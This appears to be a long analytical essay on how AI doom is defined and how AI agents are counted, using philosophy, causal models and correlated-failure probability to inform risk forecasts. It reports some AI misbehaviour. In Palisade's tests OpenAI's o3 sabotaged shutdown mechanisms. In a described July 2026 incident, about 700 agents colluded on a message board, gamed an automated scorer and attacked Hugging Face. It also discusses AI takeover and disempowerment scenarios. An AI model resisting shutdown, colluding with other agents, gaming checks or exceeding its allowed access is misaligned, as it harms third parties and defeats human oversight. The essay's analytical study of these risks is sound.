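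| Chance of regaining control | AI still in control after 100 years | AI in control forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0% |
| 1% in the first year, then half the previous year's chance | 98% | 98% |

So permanence can have a perfectly good probability within a model. The trouble is that the answer depends enormously on the model, and observation may be slow to tell us which model is right. AI would still be in control after ten years with a probability of 90% under the first assumption and 98% under the second. (The post also argues that evidence can fail to decide between rival frameworks more generally, which doesn't depend on the word "permanent".)

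Setting a date makes the question checkable, because people in 2200 could find out whether an AI that took over in 2100 was still in control. But it also changes the question, and under the first assumption the answer goes from 0% to 37%. A takeover that lasted from 2100 to 2250 would count as doom in the dated version but not in the permanent one. The dated question may be better for someone mainly concerned about the people alive in 2200, but someone who cares about the next million years would regard 150 years of AI rule as a fairly short interruption.

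Taking the endless future literally causes another difficulty. As Greaves notes, humanity can't outlast the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will be left. Every future therefore has some year after which humanity never flourishes again, so the probability of a permanent loss is 100%. The definition needs a word such as "premature", and the clairvoyant then needs to know how early a loss must be to count.

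### Judging a catastrophe by expected value

Greaves's solution is to define an existential catastrophe by how much it reduces the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of all the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Write E for that expected value as things stand, E(C) for what it would be if event C happened, and E(X) for what it would be if humanity immediately but painlessly went extinct. C is an existential catastrophe if

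E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Her main example is a worldwide dictatorship that has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1% chance of falling. Suppose the future's expected value is 100 as things stand, and that extinction or a lasting dictatorship would be worth nothing. If the dictatorship takes over, the expected value falls to about 1. This loss of 99 exceeds the 90 needed for a catastrophe, so the takeover counts as one on its first day, before anyone knows whether the dictatorship will last. It wouldn't count if we identified humanity's potential with the best future still possible, because the takeover wouldn't rule that future out.

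The definition also gives sensible results for the two AI takeovers. If humanity has a steady 1% chance each year of regaining control, AI rule lasts about 100 years on average. That is a loss of 0.01% if humanity could otherwise expect a million good years. If the chance instead shrinks rapidly, the loss is about 98%, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe.

The definition of a catastrophe has to depend on what an event causes, not what it reveals. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that is secretly impossible to overthrow. When people discover this, they expect a much worse future, but the discovery isn't the catastrophe. So E(C) has to be the value we would expect if the event C were brought about with its causes left unchanged.

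Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends on which probabilities are used. Greaves prefers the probabilities that the evaluator's evidence supports, so the same event could be a catastrophe to one observer and not to another with different evidence. She also considers objective chances, such as the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. But these chances depend on the level of description, and might differ between psychology, biology and political science. She finds this dependence unhelpfully complicated. With either version, two people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it included an existential catastrophe. The clairvoyant would have to ask whose probabilities to use and how we value different futures.

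### Separating the outcomes

John David Pressman, who writes about language models, used to tell people privately that his p(doom) was 12%, but the figure didn't correspond to any definite belief. He now distinguishes seven kinds of doom. In the mildest, machines are better than people at everything, including friendship, and people feel useless. In the second, we miss out on the long lives and abundance some of us had hoped for. In the third, drone wars and falling birth rates shrink the population. In the fourth, a new species of intelligent machines wipes us out. In the fifth, a "paperclip maximizer" AI turns everything into something worthless. In the sixth, somebody discovers a technology that can destroy civilization. In the seventh, AI keeps people alive to torture them.

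These dangers call for different precautions. Cheap autonomous weapons and cheap machine labor would be enough to cause the third, so a treaty that banned only superintelligence wouldn't prevent it. For the sixth, Pressman worries most about engineered organisms, which people could make even if no AI had the goal of harming us.

Separating the outcomes also helps people understand each other. *Levels of Doom* distinguishes a very good future from disempowerment and extinction. It observes that telling someone extinction is undesirable can miss the point, because that person may think extinction is unlikely and be arguing about something else.

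Pressman compares building advanced AI with pausing for 30 years. He guesses that a pause has a 15% chance of leading to a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilization, and that building AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. He values a future run by a humanlike successor species at 70% of a human one. If we value a good human future at 100 and the postwar world at roughly zero, the pause is worth 85. Building AI is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70, or 97, if the AI that might kill everyone would be a successor species, and 90 if it would be a paperclip maximizer.

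Pressman says he would choose the pause in the second case, but by these figures he shouldn't, since building AI is worth 90 and the pause 85. His point holds if the chance that AI kills everyone is 20%. Building AI is then worth 94 with a successor species and 80 with a paperclip maximizer, so whether it is better than the pause depends on which of the two it would be. Many people would reject his values and count the murder of everyone alive as far worse than a 30% loss. They would still need to know more than the probability of extinction to explain why they disagree with him.

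His categories are also vague. To estimate whether AI successors would be worth having, he gives probabilities that they would be conscious, exist as separate minds, care about each other, get bored, avoid merely stimulating their own reward systems, and keep learning. He multiplies these to get a 46% chance that they have all six qualities, then lowers it to a third because the list is incomplete. He also multiplies the chances that each quality is missing and uses the result, 0.00004%, as the probability of the paperclip maximizer. If the qualities are independent, that is the chance that all six are missing, but an AI could be worthless even if it lacked only some of them. His figures imply a 54% chance that the successors have some of these qualities and lack others, and he doesn't estimate how many of those futures would be worth having.

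## What counts as one agent

Pressman's estimate includes a probability that AI successors would exist as separate minds, so he needs some idea of where one mind ends and the next begins. We usually count people by counting bodies, but a program can run as a million copies, and a company can carry out a plan that no single employee knows in full. There is often more than one reasonable place to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment.

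### Four conditions and a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Building on earlier work in philosophy, they require the system to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to what it senses in pursuit of that goal. They argue that we can't tell whether a system meets any of these four conditions without first choosing how to apply that condition. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

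The table applies two frames to an ordinary thermostat.

| Condition | One frame | Another frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The box on the wall | The box, the heater and the person who sets the dial |
| Source of action | The box switches on the heater | Cold air moves a part inside the box |
| Goal | To keep the room at 20°C | None, since it is only a switch |
| Adaptation | Heating more when the room cools counts | Only a change in its rule counts, and the rule never changes |

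The thermostat is an agent in one frame but not in the other, though neither gets any fact about the device wrong.

More complicated systems raise the same problems. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. For a program that learns with a neural network, we could draw the agent's boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the agent's best strategy may depend on which we choose. Researchers who look for agents in causal diagrams find that what counts as an agent can depend on which variables they include, although most of us would say that when a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the action came from the ball and its operator.

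Goals are the hardest condition to specify because any behavior fits some goal. We could describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of appearing to be a rock. A goal that assigns zero value to every outcome is consistent with anything a system does, because it makes all behavior equally good.

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument, without defining frames mathematically, and leave a formal proof to later work. That proof would need to address whether we can make all four choices independently. If we can, then whether a system meets all the conditions together will depend on the frame whenever any one condition does. But the choices may limit each other. For example, if we draw the boundary around the thermostat's dial alone, nothing inside it can sense the temperature. A system might therefore meet each condition in some frame without meeting all four in any single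 frame.

They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency depends on them. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but this causes no trouble because we can convert exactly between frames. Someone walking forward at 5 km/h inside a train going 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the ground. Nobody has a similar conversion for agents, so two people who count them differently may have no way to reconcile their answers.

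### Choosing the frame that predicts best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a way to decide when to treat something as an agent. We can usually predict a chess program's move much more easily by assuming that it wants to win and asking what a good player would do than by tracing the currents in its circuits or studying its code. Dennett called the first approach the intentional stance. Abel and colleagues suggest turning it into a rule for choosing frames, under which we should treat a system as an agent when that best predicts or explains its behavior.

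This rule excludes the silly cases. Saying that a rock wants to reach the bottom of a hill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. Similarly, we can predict the behavior of a thermostat stuck on 20°C just as well by assuming that its reading never changes as by assuming that it has a goal.

The rule is less decisive when several descriptions are useful. Suppose ten AI programs are working together on a piece of software. Treating them as one agent with one goal may be enough to predict whether they will finish by Friday, but we probably need to treat them as ten agents to predict which one will edit a particular file.

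The best count of agents can also change as more actions are observed, even if the programs stay the same. One standard way to balance accuracy against simplicity is to add the bits needed to state a description to the bits needed to correct its mistakes, and to prefer the smaller total. Suppose it takes 200 bits to describe one agent's goals and 2,000 to describe ten agents' goals, and that corrections take 0.6 bits per action with the one-agent description and 0.4 with the ten-agent description. After 1,000 actions, the one-agent description is better, with a total of 800 bits against 2,400. After 20,000 actions, the ten-agent description is better, with 10,000 bits against 12,200.

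Dennett's rule therefore gives a definite answer once we have decided what to predict, how much data to use, and how to penalize complexity. We can give reasons for those decisions, so they aren't arbitrary the way a rock's goals are. But forecasters can test a frame only on today's systems, and the frame that predicts those best may work poorly for the systems of 2100.

### When a group can be modelled as one agent

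*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns the idea of predictive success into a mathematical test of whether a group counts as one agent. It separates what happens, such as the moves in a game, from the rules that produce it, such as the players' strategies. A strategy belongs to an agent with a certain goal if it is always a best response, meaning that whatever the other rules are, no other strategy would serve that goal better on average.

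To test a group, they compare a detailed model that includes every member with a coarse model that has a single agent in the group's place. They also need a translation from one to the other. Let V be the outcomes in the detailed model, τ(V) a summary of them, and V* the outcomes in the coarse model. Someone then makes a change y to the detailed model, such as altering the rewards, and ω(y) is the matching change to the coarse one. The coarse model is valid if

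P(τ(V); y) = P*(V*; ω(y))

for every change that has a translation. In words, we must get the same probabilities whether we make the change in the detailed model and summarize the result, or translate the change first and run the coarse model. It isn't enough for the coarse model to match the group's ordinary behavior, because it also has to predict what the group would do under different conditions.

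Their main example is the actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at the reward itself. Suppose state 0 earns a reward 10% of the time and state 1 does 90% of the time. Action A has a 20% chance of leading to state 1, and action B has a 70% chance. An accurate critic predicts 0.26 for A (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) and 0.66 for B, so the actor picks B. If an engineer swaps the rewards for the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to A.

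Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single agent that maximized reward would make the same choices, whatever the rewards and the effects of the two actions, so the one-agent model is valid. This matters for safety because a standard test of incentives, applied to the parts separately, suggests that neither has any reason to manipulate the state of the world. The whole system does, since changing the state is how it gets rewards. But the one-agent model leaves out the critic, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's predictions.

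The goal that values everything equally is also a problem here, because it makes every strategy a best response, so every variable in the model counts as an agent. The model's predictions are then never false, but only because it makes no real ones. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its strategy differs between at least two sets of conditions.

They can then rule out some collective agents. If every part of a group follows a fixed rule whatever the rest of the world is like, the group can't be a non-trivial agent. A hundred vending machines, for example, don't form an agent with its own strategy. The proof requires that every change to the coarse model has a counterpart in the detailed one, and that the coarse model keeps all the information about what the group is responding to. Otherwise a fixed rule could seem to change. For example, a heater might always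 come on below 18°C, while the coarse model records only whether the room is "cool" (15 to 20°C). If "cool" rooms become colder on average, the heater will come on in them more often and will seem to have changed its strategy.

This result's implications for language models are less clear. A trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, usually stay the same while people use it, so we could describe it as following a fixed rule. But its developers would have trained it differently if the world's rewards had been different, so in a causal model that includes training, its rule responds to the world. The theorem could therefore rule out a collective agent when the causal model leaves out training, without ruling one out when training is included.

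Two agents can also share a goal without forming one agent. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets one point if both choose 0, two if both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose 1 twice, so modeling the pair as one agent is wrong here. The model becomes right if each player expects the other to adapt to its choice, because both will then choose 1.

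### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to see when treating a country as if it had wants of its own predicts what it does. In the simulation, five countries with 1,000 citizens between them each voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point but suffered from the world total. The researchers then made citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by modelling each country as one agent with preferences like a citizen's. They trained the prediction model on 1,000 such changes and tested it on 500 others.

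The table compares its average error, added up over the five countries, with the error from assuming that pollution would stay at its original level.

| How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Error assuming no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the level with the highest total benefit for its citizens | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Picks the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
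| Lets a randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result mainly checks the method, because the citizens' summed preferences have the same mathematical form as the preferences assumed for a country. The result for median voting is more informative, since nothing guaranteed that a country would behave like one agent. Both results come from simulations with simple citizens, and a prediction of no change is easy to beat when the researchers have just changed everybody's preferences.

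A country run by a randomly chosen citizen stops looking like an agent only when the description leaves out who was chosen. Once we know who is in charge, the country behaves exactly like an agent with that person's preferences. Whether it is an agent therefore depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the choice of which variables to include.

### Conversations, characters and weights

In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah. Pando has about 47,000 genetically identical trees growing from one root system. Someone can cut down a single tree without felling the others, yet by some estimates Pando is the largest organism on Earth. A logger and a geneticist could reasonably count very different numbers of plants there.

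We face a similar choice about what to count as "the AI." The table lists the main candidates Kulveit discusses and a problem with each.

| Candidate | What its parts share | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The exchange so far | Its personality can change partway through |
| A character | Traits and values | Other weights could probably support the same character |
| A set of weights | One trained network | It can behave very differently in different conversations |
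| A model family | A name and a fairly consistent character | Updates may eventually replace every part |
| All current AIs | Similar training | Nothing directs them as a whole |

To show that the last candidate is plausible, Kulveit points to European colonizers, who transformed whole continents without a common plan because they had similar beliefs and incentives. He also invites readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make the hands fence. A real fight is difficult because the same person knows what both hands are about to do. Safety plans that rely on AI systems checking or opposing each other might fail for the same reason if the systems are really one agent. Kulveit recommends asking whether any conclusion about AI safety would still hold if a different candidate were treated as the individual.

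Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, try to narrow the choice with evidence from inside language models. They ask which parts of a system would share a mind if the system has one. Hardware is a poor candidate because one step of a conversation might run in a New York data center and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. The weights alone are also a poor candidate because the same weights produce very different behavior.

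They consider the conversation a stronger candidate for a single agent. A language model stores some of the results of processing earlier words and uses them when it predicts the next one. These results connect the steps of a conversation, contrary to some philosophers' objection that only the transcript and the weights do. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by today's standards, the prediction at the 101st word or word fragment uses 64,000 of these stored results.

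Characters also have a basis inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had gradually begun to describe itself as conscious. Without changing the transcript, they shifted the stored results from the model's earlier replies slightly toward those of an ordinary assistant. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the shift and a language model every time with it. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of conversation.

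If characters matter this much, a conversation whose character changes halfway might contain two minds. Or a mind might be the machinery in the model that produces a given character, wherever it appears. Suppose a model has 1,000 conversations, and in each one it drifts once from the usual assistant to the same second character. There are 1,000 minds if we count conversations, 2,000 if we count stretches of one character within a conversation, and two if we count each character once across all conversations.

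Beckmann and Butlin conclude that all three views are serious candidates. They rely partly on a view close to Dennett's, on which we should attribute minds in whatever way best predicts behavior. That rule helped them reject some of the options, but the counts from the remaining three can differ by a factor of a thousand.

How people describe an AI system to itself may also affect where its boundary lies. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites work by Douglas and colleagues showing that different descriptions of a model's identity can change its behavior. Palisade Research, a safety group, found similar effects in shutdown tests. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, but it resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Several models that already resisted did so more when warned in the prompt that this was their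 only copy and would never run again.

### How the law might count AIs

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant, a version of Anthropic's Claude, makes 17 copies of itself and gets help from AIs made by several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the group has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility. There might be 18 Claudes to blame, or one, or a single agent that includes the other companies' systems.

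For some purposes, the law only needs to connect each action to a responsible person, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. They think this won't be enough, because owners often can't predict or supervise what their AIs do. The law would then have to give the AIs themselves a reason to behave, for example by taking away money they need for their goals. That requires thick identity, which means sorting AIs into lasting units with coherent goals.

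They explain why with an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose the authorities always blame Anna, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. Now suppose each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes while Betty keeps committing them. To deter them, the law has to punish both, as if they were one agent.

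The right number of agents depends on the purpose of the count, as the twins show. The two players who got stuck choosing 0 share a goal completely, so a court that wanted to deter them should treat them as one agent, but someone trying to predict their moves should treat them as two.

Real AI systems would make the sorting harder. An AI might exist for only a few minutes, or its owner might replace its weights, instructions and memory one at a time until none of the original is left. Its goals are also hard to observe, since two copies can behave alike while pursuing different ends. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of company that people would own and AIs would run. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and companies that chose badly would tend to run out of money. Each surviving company should then behave like a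 single agent. If this worked, the number of AI agents in the economy would depend partly on company law, which nobody can predict for 2100.

### One attack by about 700 agents

An incident in July 2026 raised the same question. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposed to work alone. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on a message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

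These figures count runs, where a run is one copy of a model working on one task. Counting models gives a much smaller number. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes most of the activity to a single internal OpenAI model and roughly 5% to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. If we count each set of weights as one agent, then one agent with hundreds of copies carried out most of the attack.

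There is some evidence that the whole group behaved like one agent. Wijk and colleagues describe joint projects that achieved things no member could have done alone. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. The coordinator had taken over from an earlier agent with the same task, so the organization didn't depend on a single run.

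Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, but these sacrifices are weak evidence that the agents were parts of a whole with a single collective goal. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the group recruited agents that were close to the end of their runs or believed they had already spoiled their chances. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Even a slight preference for helping others would lead an agent with nothing to lose to make that choice.

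Other evidence points to many agents. They asked each other questions, vetoed each other's plans and duplicated each other's work, and about 500 of those that communicated never joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and had a common interest in fooling the same automated scorer, but as the two-player game shows, a common interest doesn't turn several agents into one.

To apply the test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose, investigators would need to know how the group would have responded to changes. For example, they could rerun the episode without the coordinator, or with a different scoring system, and see whether a one-agent model predicted the result. Nobody has reported such an experiment, and the existing record is hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, and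 their data omitted a small part of the activity.

On this evidence, "an organization of many agents" seems the best description, because it accounts for the coordinator and the joint projects as well as the vetoes and the agents that stayed out. Treating the group as a single agent might still be enough to predict whether it would try another method after one failed.

A forecasting question about the incident would have needed to define what counts as one agent. Suppose someone had asked in 2025 how many AI agents would take part in the largest AI-run cyberattack of July 2026. Assuming this incident was that attack, the answer is about 700 if we count runs, two if we count the models named in the investigation, and one if we count the organization. How this choice affects a risk estimate depends on whether the agents counted can fail, or cause harm, independently of each other.

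## How the choice of agents changes the estimated risk

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI system, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of doing something seriously harmful this year. We should expect one harmful copy on average. But the chance of any harm depends on whether the copies behave like 1,000 separate agents or like one.

### A thousand copies

If 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and the copies are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If they all share a single disposition, either every copy is harmful or none is, so the chance that at least one is harmful is 0.1%.

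Real copies probably fall somewhere in between, since they share weights but work on different tasks. Statisticians often describe such cases with a beta-binomial model. In this model, all the copies have the same unknown rate of harm, and a beta distribution represents the uncertainty about that rate. Given the rate, each copy acts independently.

Let p be the average rate and ρ the correlation between any two copies. If we learn that one copy is harmful, the chance that another one is rises from p to p + ρ(1 − p). With a correlation of 0.1, it rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The probability that at least one of n copies is harmful is

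1 − Π (b + i)/(a + b + i), multiplying over i from 0 to n − 1,

where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. Here a is 0.009 and b is 8.991, and for 1,000 copies the result is about 4%.

Now suppose that people would shut down a few harmful copies before they did any damage, and that a disaster requires at least 500 harmful copies together.

| How the copies are related | One harmful copy is enough | At least 500 are needed |
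|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | less than 1 in 10^1,200 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 4% | about 4 in a million |
| One shared disposition | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Treating the copies as one agent lowers the estimate in the first column and raises it in the second. Independent copies are more dangerous if five or fewer are enough to cause a disaster, but copies with a shared disposition are more dangerous if it takes six or more.

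A forecaster who considers independence and a shared disposition equally likely should average the two rows, which gives 32% if one copy is enough and 0.05% if 500 are needed. Compared with assuming independence, averaging halves the first estimate and raises the second from almost zero. Compared with assuming a shared disposition, it raises the first about 300-fold and halves the second. Uncertainty about agent boundaries is therefore no general reason to expect either a high risk or a low one.

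How we count agents also affects how much we can learn from a good record. Suppose the 1,000 copies get through the year without doing harm, and the company starts 1,000 more. If the copies are independent and the 0.1% rate is right, the chance that at least one new copy does harm is still 63%. If their behavior has a correlation of 0.1, the chance falls from 4% to 0.6%. If they share a disposition, the chance falls to zero, provided the new copies face the same conditions as the old ones.

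Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face, which is some evidence that the agents' decisions were not independent. But the agents could read each other's messages, so their shared weights may explain only part of the agreement.

### One winner or many

The simplest forecasts of AI catastrophe have one main agent that outwits everybody and seizes control. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner (2021) objects that such a system would have rivals. He points out that competition already keeps powerful agents such as China and Amazon in check. For AI to disempower humanity, he argues, many different systems would have to fail in the same way and deceive people together. American and Chinese military AIs, for example, would have to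 stop opposing each other. This is close to the case in which a disaster requires 500 roughly independent copies.

Carlsmith replied in the same document that people could lose power without any one AI system winning, just as chimpanzees have little say in what happens to them even though no single human rules the world. He imagined several powerful AI systems, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website. They are strong enough to hold each other in check, but people can no longer compete with any of them.

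Carlsmith also doubts that the failures would be independent. If nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. But he doesn't assume that the misaligned systems would cooperate. They might fight each other, and the fighting might or might not leave room for people.

Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith mainly disagree about whether people would stay competitive with the AI tools they can control. Aschenbrenner expects narrower AI systems to provide plenty of defensive power. Carlsmith thinks this would at best give people more time, because the misaligned systems would keep improving. A forecast about a single system seizing control can't resolve this disagreement. It can represent a sudden coup, but it assigns zero probability to a world run by competing click-maximizers, however bad that world is for people.

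### Shares of the world's thinking

We could also add up thinking instead of counting systems. In her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asks how much "cognitive labor", or useful thinking, will go towards bad futures and how much towards good ones. She leaves human thinking out of the total because she expects AI to do so much more. The table shows her guesses, which she describes as made up.

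| Quantity | Guess |
|---|---|
| Share of AI thinking done by systems that are agents | 28% |
| Share of their own thinking that these agents can use for their own goals | 50% |
| Share of all other AI thinking that the agents gain control of | 20% |
| Share of the agents' goals that are bad for us | 50% |

The agents control 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2, or about 28%, of all AI thinking. Half of that, or 14% of the total, serves bad goals.

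This 14% is an average share of thinking, not a probability of doom. It could mean that 14% of thinking serves bad goals in every future, or that all of it does in one future out of seven. Grace therefore built a second model with a range for each quantity. In 27% of its futures, more thinking went towards bad outcomes than good ones. She lowered this to about 18%, partly because agents with different bad goals would get in each other's way and partly because people might still own most of the property. Her total for all kinds of AI doom was 19%, and she warned that she might change it the next day.

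Splitting one AI agent into ten with the same goals doesn't change the expected 14% share of thinking that goes to bad goals, which is an advantage. But the probability of doom also depends on how many agents are independent, and Grace's four guesses are the same however many there are. Suppose good goals get 20% of all thinking. If there are thousands of agents and each one's goals are good or bad independently, bad goals get close to 14% in every future and always lose to the good ones. If all the agents share the same goals, bad goals get 28% in half of all futures and none in the rest, so they win half the time.

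She also needs a boundary between agents and tools. If a planning program directs a hundred simpler programs, we could call the planner an agent and the rest its tools, or treat the whole system as one agent. If we counted all AI thinking as the work of agents and kept her other guesses, the share serving bad goals would rise from 14% to 25%. If we counted none of it that way, the formula would still give 10%, even though there would be no agents to gain control. So the 20% in the third row can't stay fixed when the first row changes.

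Grace's model can represent futures in which one or many AI agents pursue bad goals, but it is less suited to futures that go badly even though no AI intends that outcome.

### Drift without a hostile agent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a future. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they can't function without them. About 60% of US GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does nearly all the work, most people lose the income that makes companies care what they want.

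This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone, even if each system does exactly what its owner asked. A company that insists on human managers loses customers to one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, much as some governments with oil revenue do now.

Fixing one institution can also make people more dependent on another. If the state distributes the wealth AI produces, people depend on the state for income when it no longer depends on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't expect the usual checks and balances to be enough.

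Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy. For example, if people start with all the income and theirs doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, they end up with a tenth of the total. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford basic goods because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which could lead to human extinction.

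A forecaster who asks only whether an AI will try to seize power leaves all of this out. Kulveit and colleagues don't put a probability on gradual disempowerment, and their scenario doesn't include a coup. It also depends on competition continuing for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. But mass unemployment could bring down governments, and a war could destroy data centers. A probability for gradual disempowerment therefore has to include the chance that AI development continues through the upheaval it causes.

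### General intelligence spread over many systems

Many forecasts start from the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, usually meaning an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this ability may first appear in a network of more limited systems. In its example, four systems can together produce a financial report even if none of them could do it alone. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary.

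They expect networks like this partly because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs. Whether such a network is one agent with its own goals is a separate question, which the test Jørgensen and colleagues propose could help answer.

Suppose general intelligence requires 100 kinds of task and each of four systems can do 40 of them. Together the systems might cover only 40 kinds, if they all have the same abilities, or all 100, if their abilities differ enough. A forecaster who tests the systems one at a time would see the same scores in both cases, and might predict that AGI will arrive years later than it does.

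There may be no clear date to forecast either. Skills could build up slowly across the network, or a better program for assigning tasks could suddenly make existing systems far more capable. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody will notice the change at first, and suggest watching for tasks that the network routinely solves but no member can solve alone.

They recommend several layers of protection, including market rules, safety standards for each system and outside monitoring. These layers, like those in the AI survival stories, could all fail for the same reason, for example if much of the network and its monitors were copies of one model.

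This account covers AI's future capabilities and who will have them. It can represent an AGI that no company built on purpose, but it doesn't give the probability that such an AGI would cause a disaster.

### Adding the forecasts together

It is tempting to treat these as separate dangers and add up their probabilities. For any two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

We can leave out the last term only if the two events can't both happen.

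In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gives a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gives an "additional" 50% chance that people keep control at first but gradually hand the world over to AI and die out that way. He correctly adds these to get an 85% chance of extinction by about 2050, because the two don't overlap. In reply to a reader's question, he explained that a loss of control that leads to extinction through automated industry counts only towards the 35%.

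Because Critch calls the 50% "additional", it adds to the 35% for a total of 85%. The total would be 67.5% if these were the probabilities of two independent events, and 50% if every future in the first group also belonged to the second. His wording also implies a 77% chance of extinction by gradual handover if the first danger is avoided, since that outcome accounts for 50 of the remaining 65 percentage points.

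Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a more general way to avoid double counting. They divide futures according to whether AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. Let C be such a catastrophe and Q the chance that humanity then avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. If E means that at least one of those three happens, then

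P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

They don't estimate any of these. If there were a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 70% chance of avoiding all three outcomes afterwards, and a 4% chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe, the total would be 3% (30% of 10%) plus 4%, or 7%. Gradual disempowerment can fall into the group without a catastrophe, because people could still lose power permanently. The two percentages can be added even if the same competitive pressure makes both groups more likely, because no future belongs to both.

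Published figures still can't be added together. Grace's 18% and Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% both cover futures in which AI agents with bad goals take control, so their sum would count many of those futures twice. It would also mix two people's beliefs. The probability that AGI will be spread over a network can't be added to either figure, because such a network might seize power, gain it gradually or do no harm.

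Coups and gradual disempowerment can also happen in the same future. Suppose companies hand more and more decisions to AI for 30 years, and then one system seizes whatever power people have left. A forecaster could follow Critch and classify this future by the event after which people could no longer save themselves. To do that, the forecaster would have to judge whether people could still have taken back control in year 29, just before the coup.

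### Forecasts that avoid naming agents

Perhaps we can avoid the problem by forecasting totals. We can count how many people are alive in 2100, or how much food there is per person, without knowing whether the machines around them are one agent or a million.

If each harmful copy among the 1,000 destroys $1 million of property, the expected loss is $1 million whether the copies' behavior is independent, partly correlated or identical. An insurer who wanted only the average loss could therefore ignore the boundaries between them.

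An insurer that would go bankrupt after losing $500 million could not ignore whether the copies fail together, because it would go bankrupt if at least 500 of them caused harm. The chance of that ranges from practically zero to 0.1%. Human extinction is more like the bankruptcy than the average loss. We can define extinction without naming any agents, but its probability may still depend on how many systems fail together.

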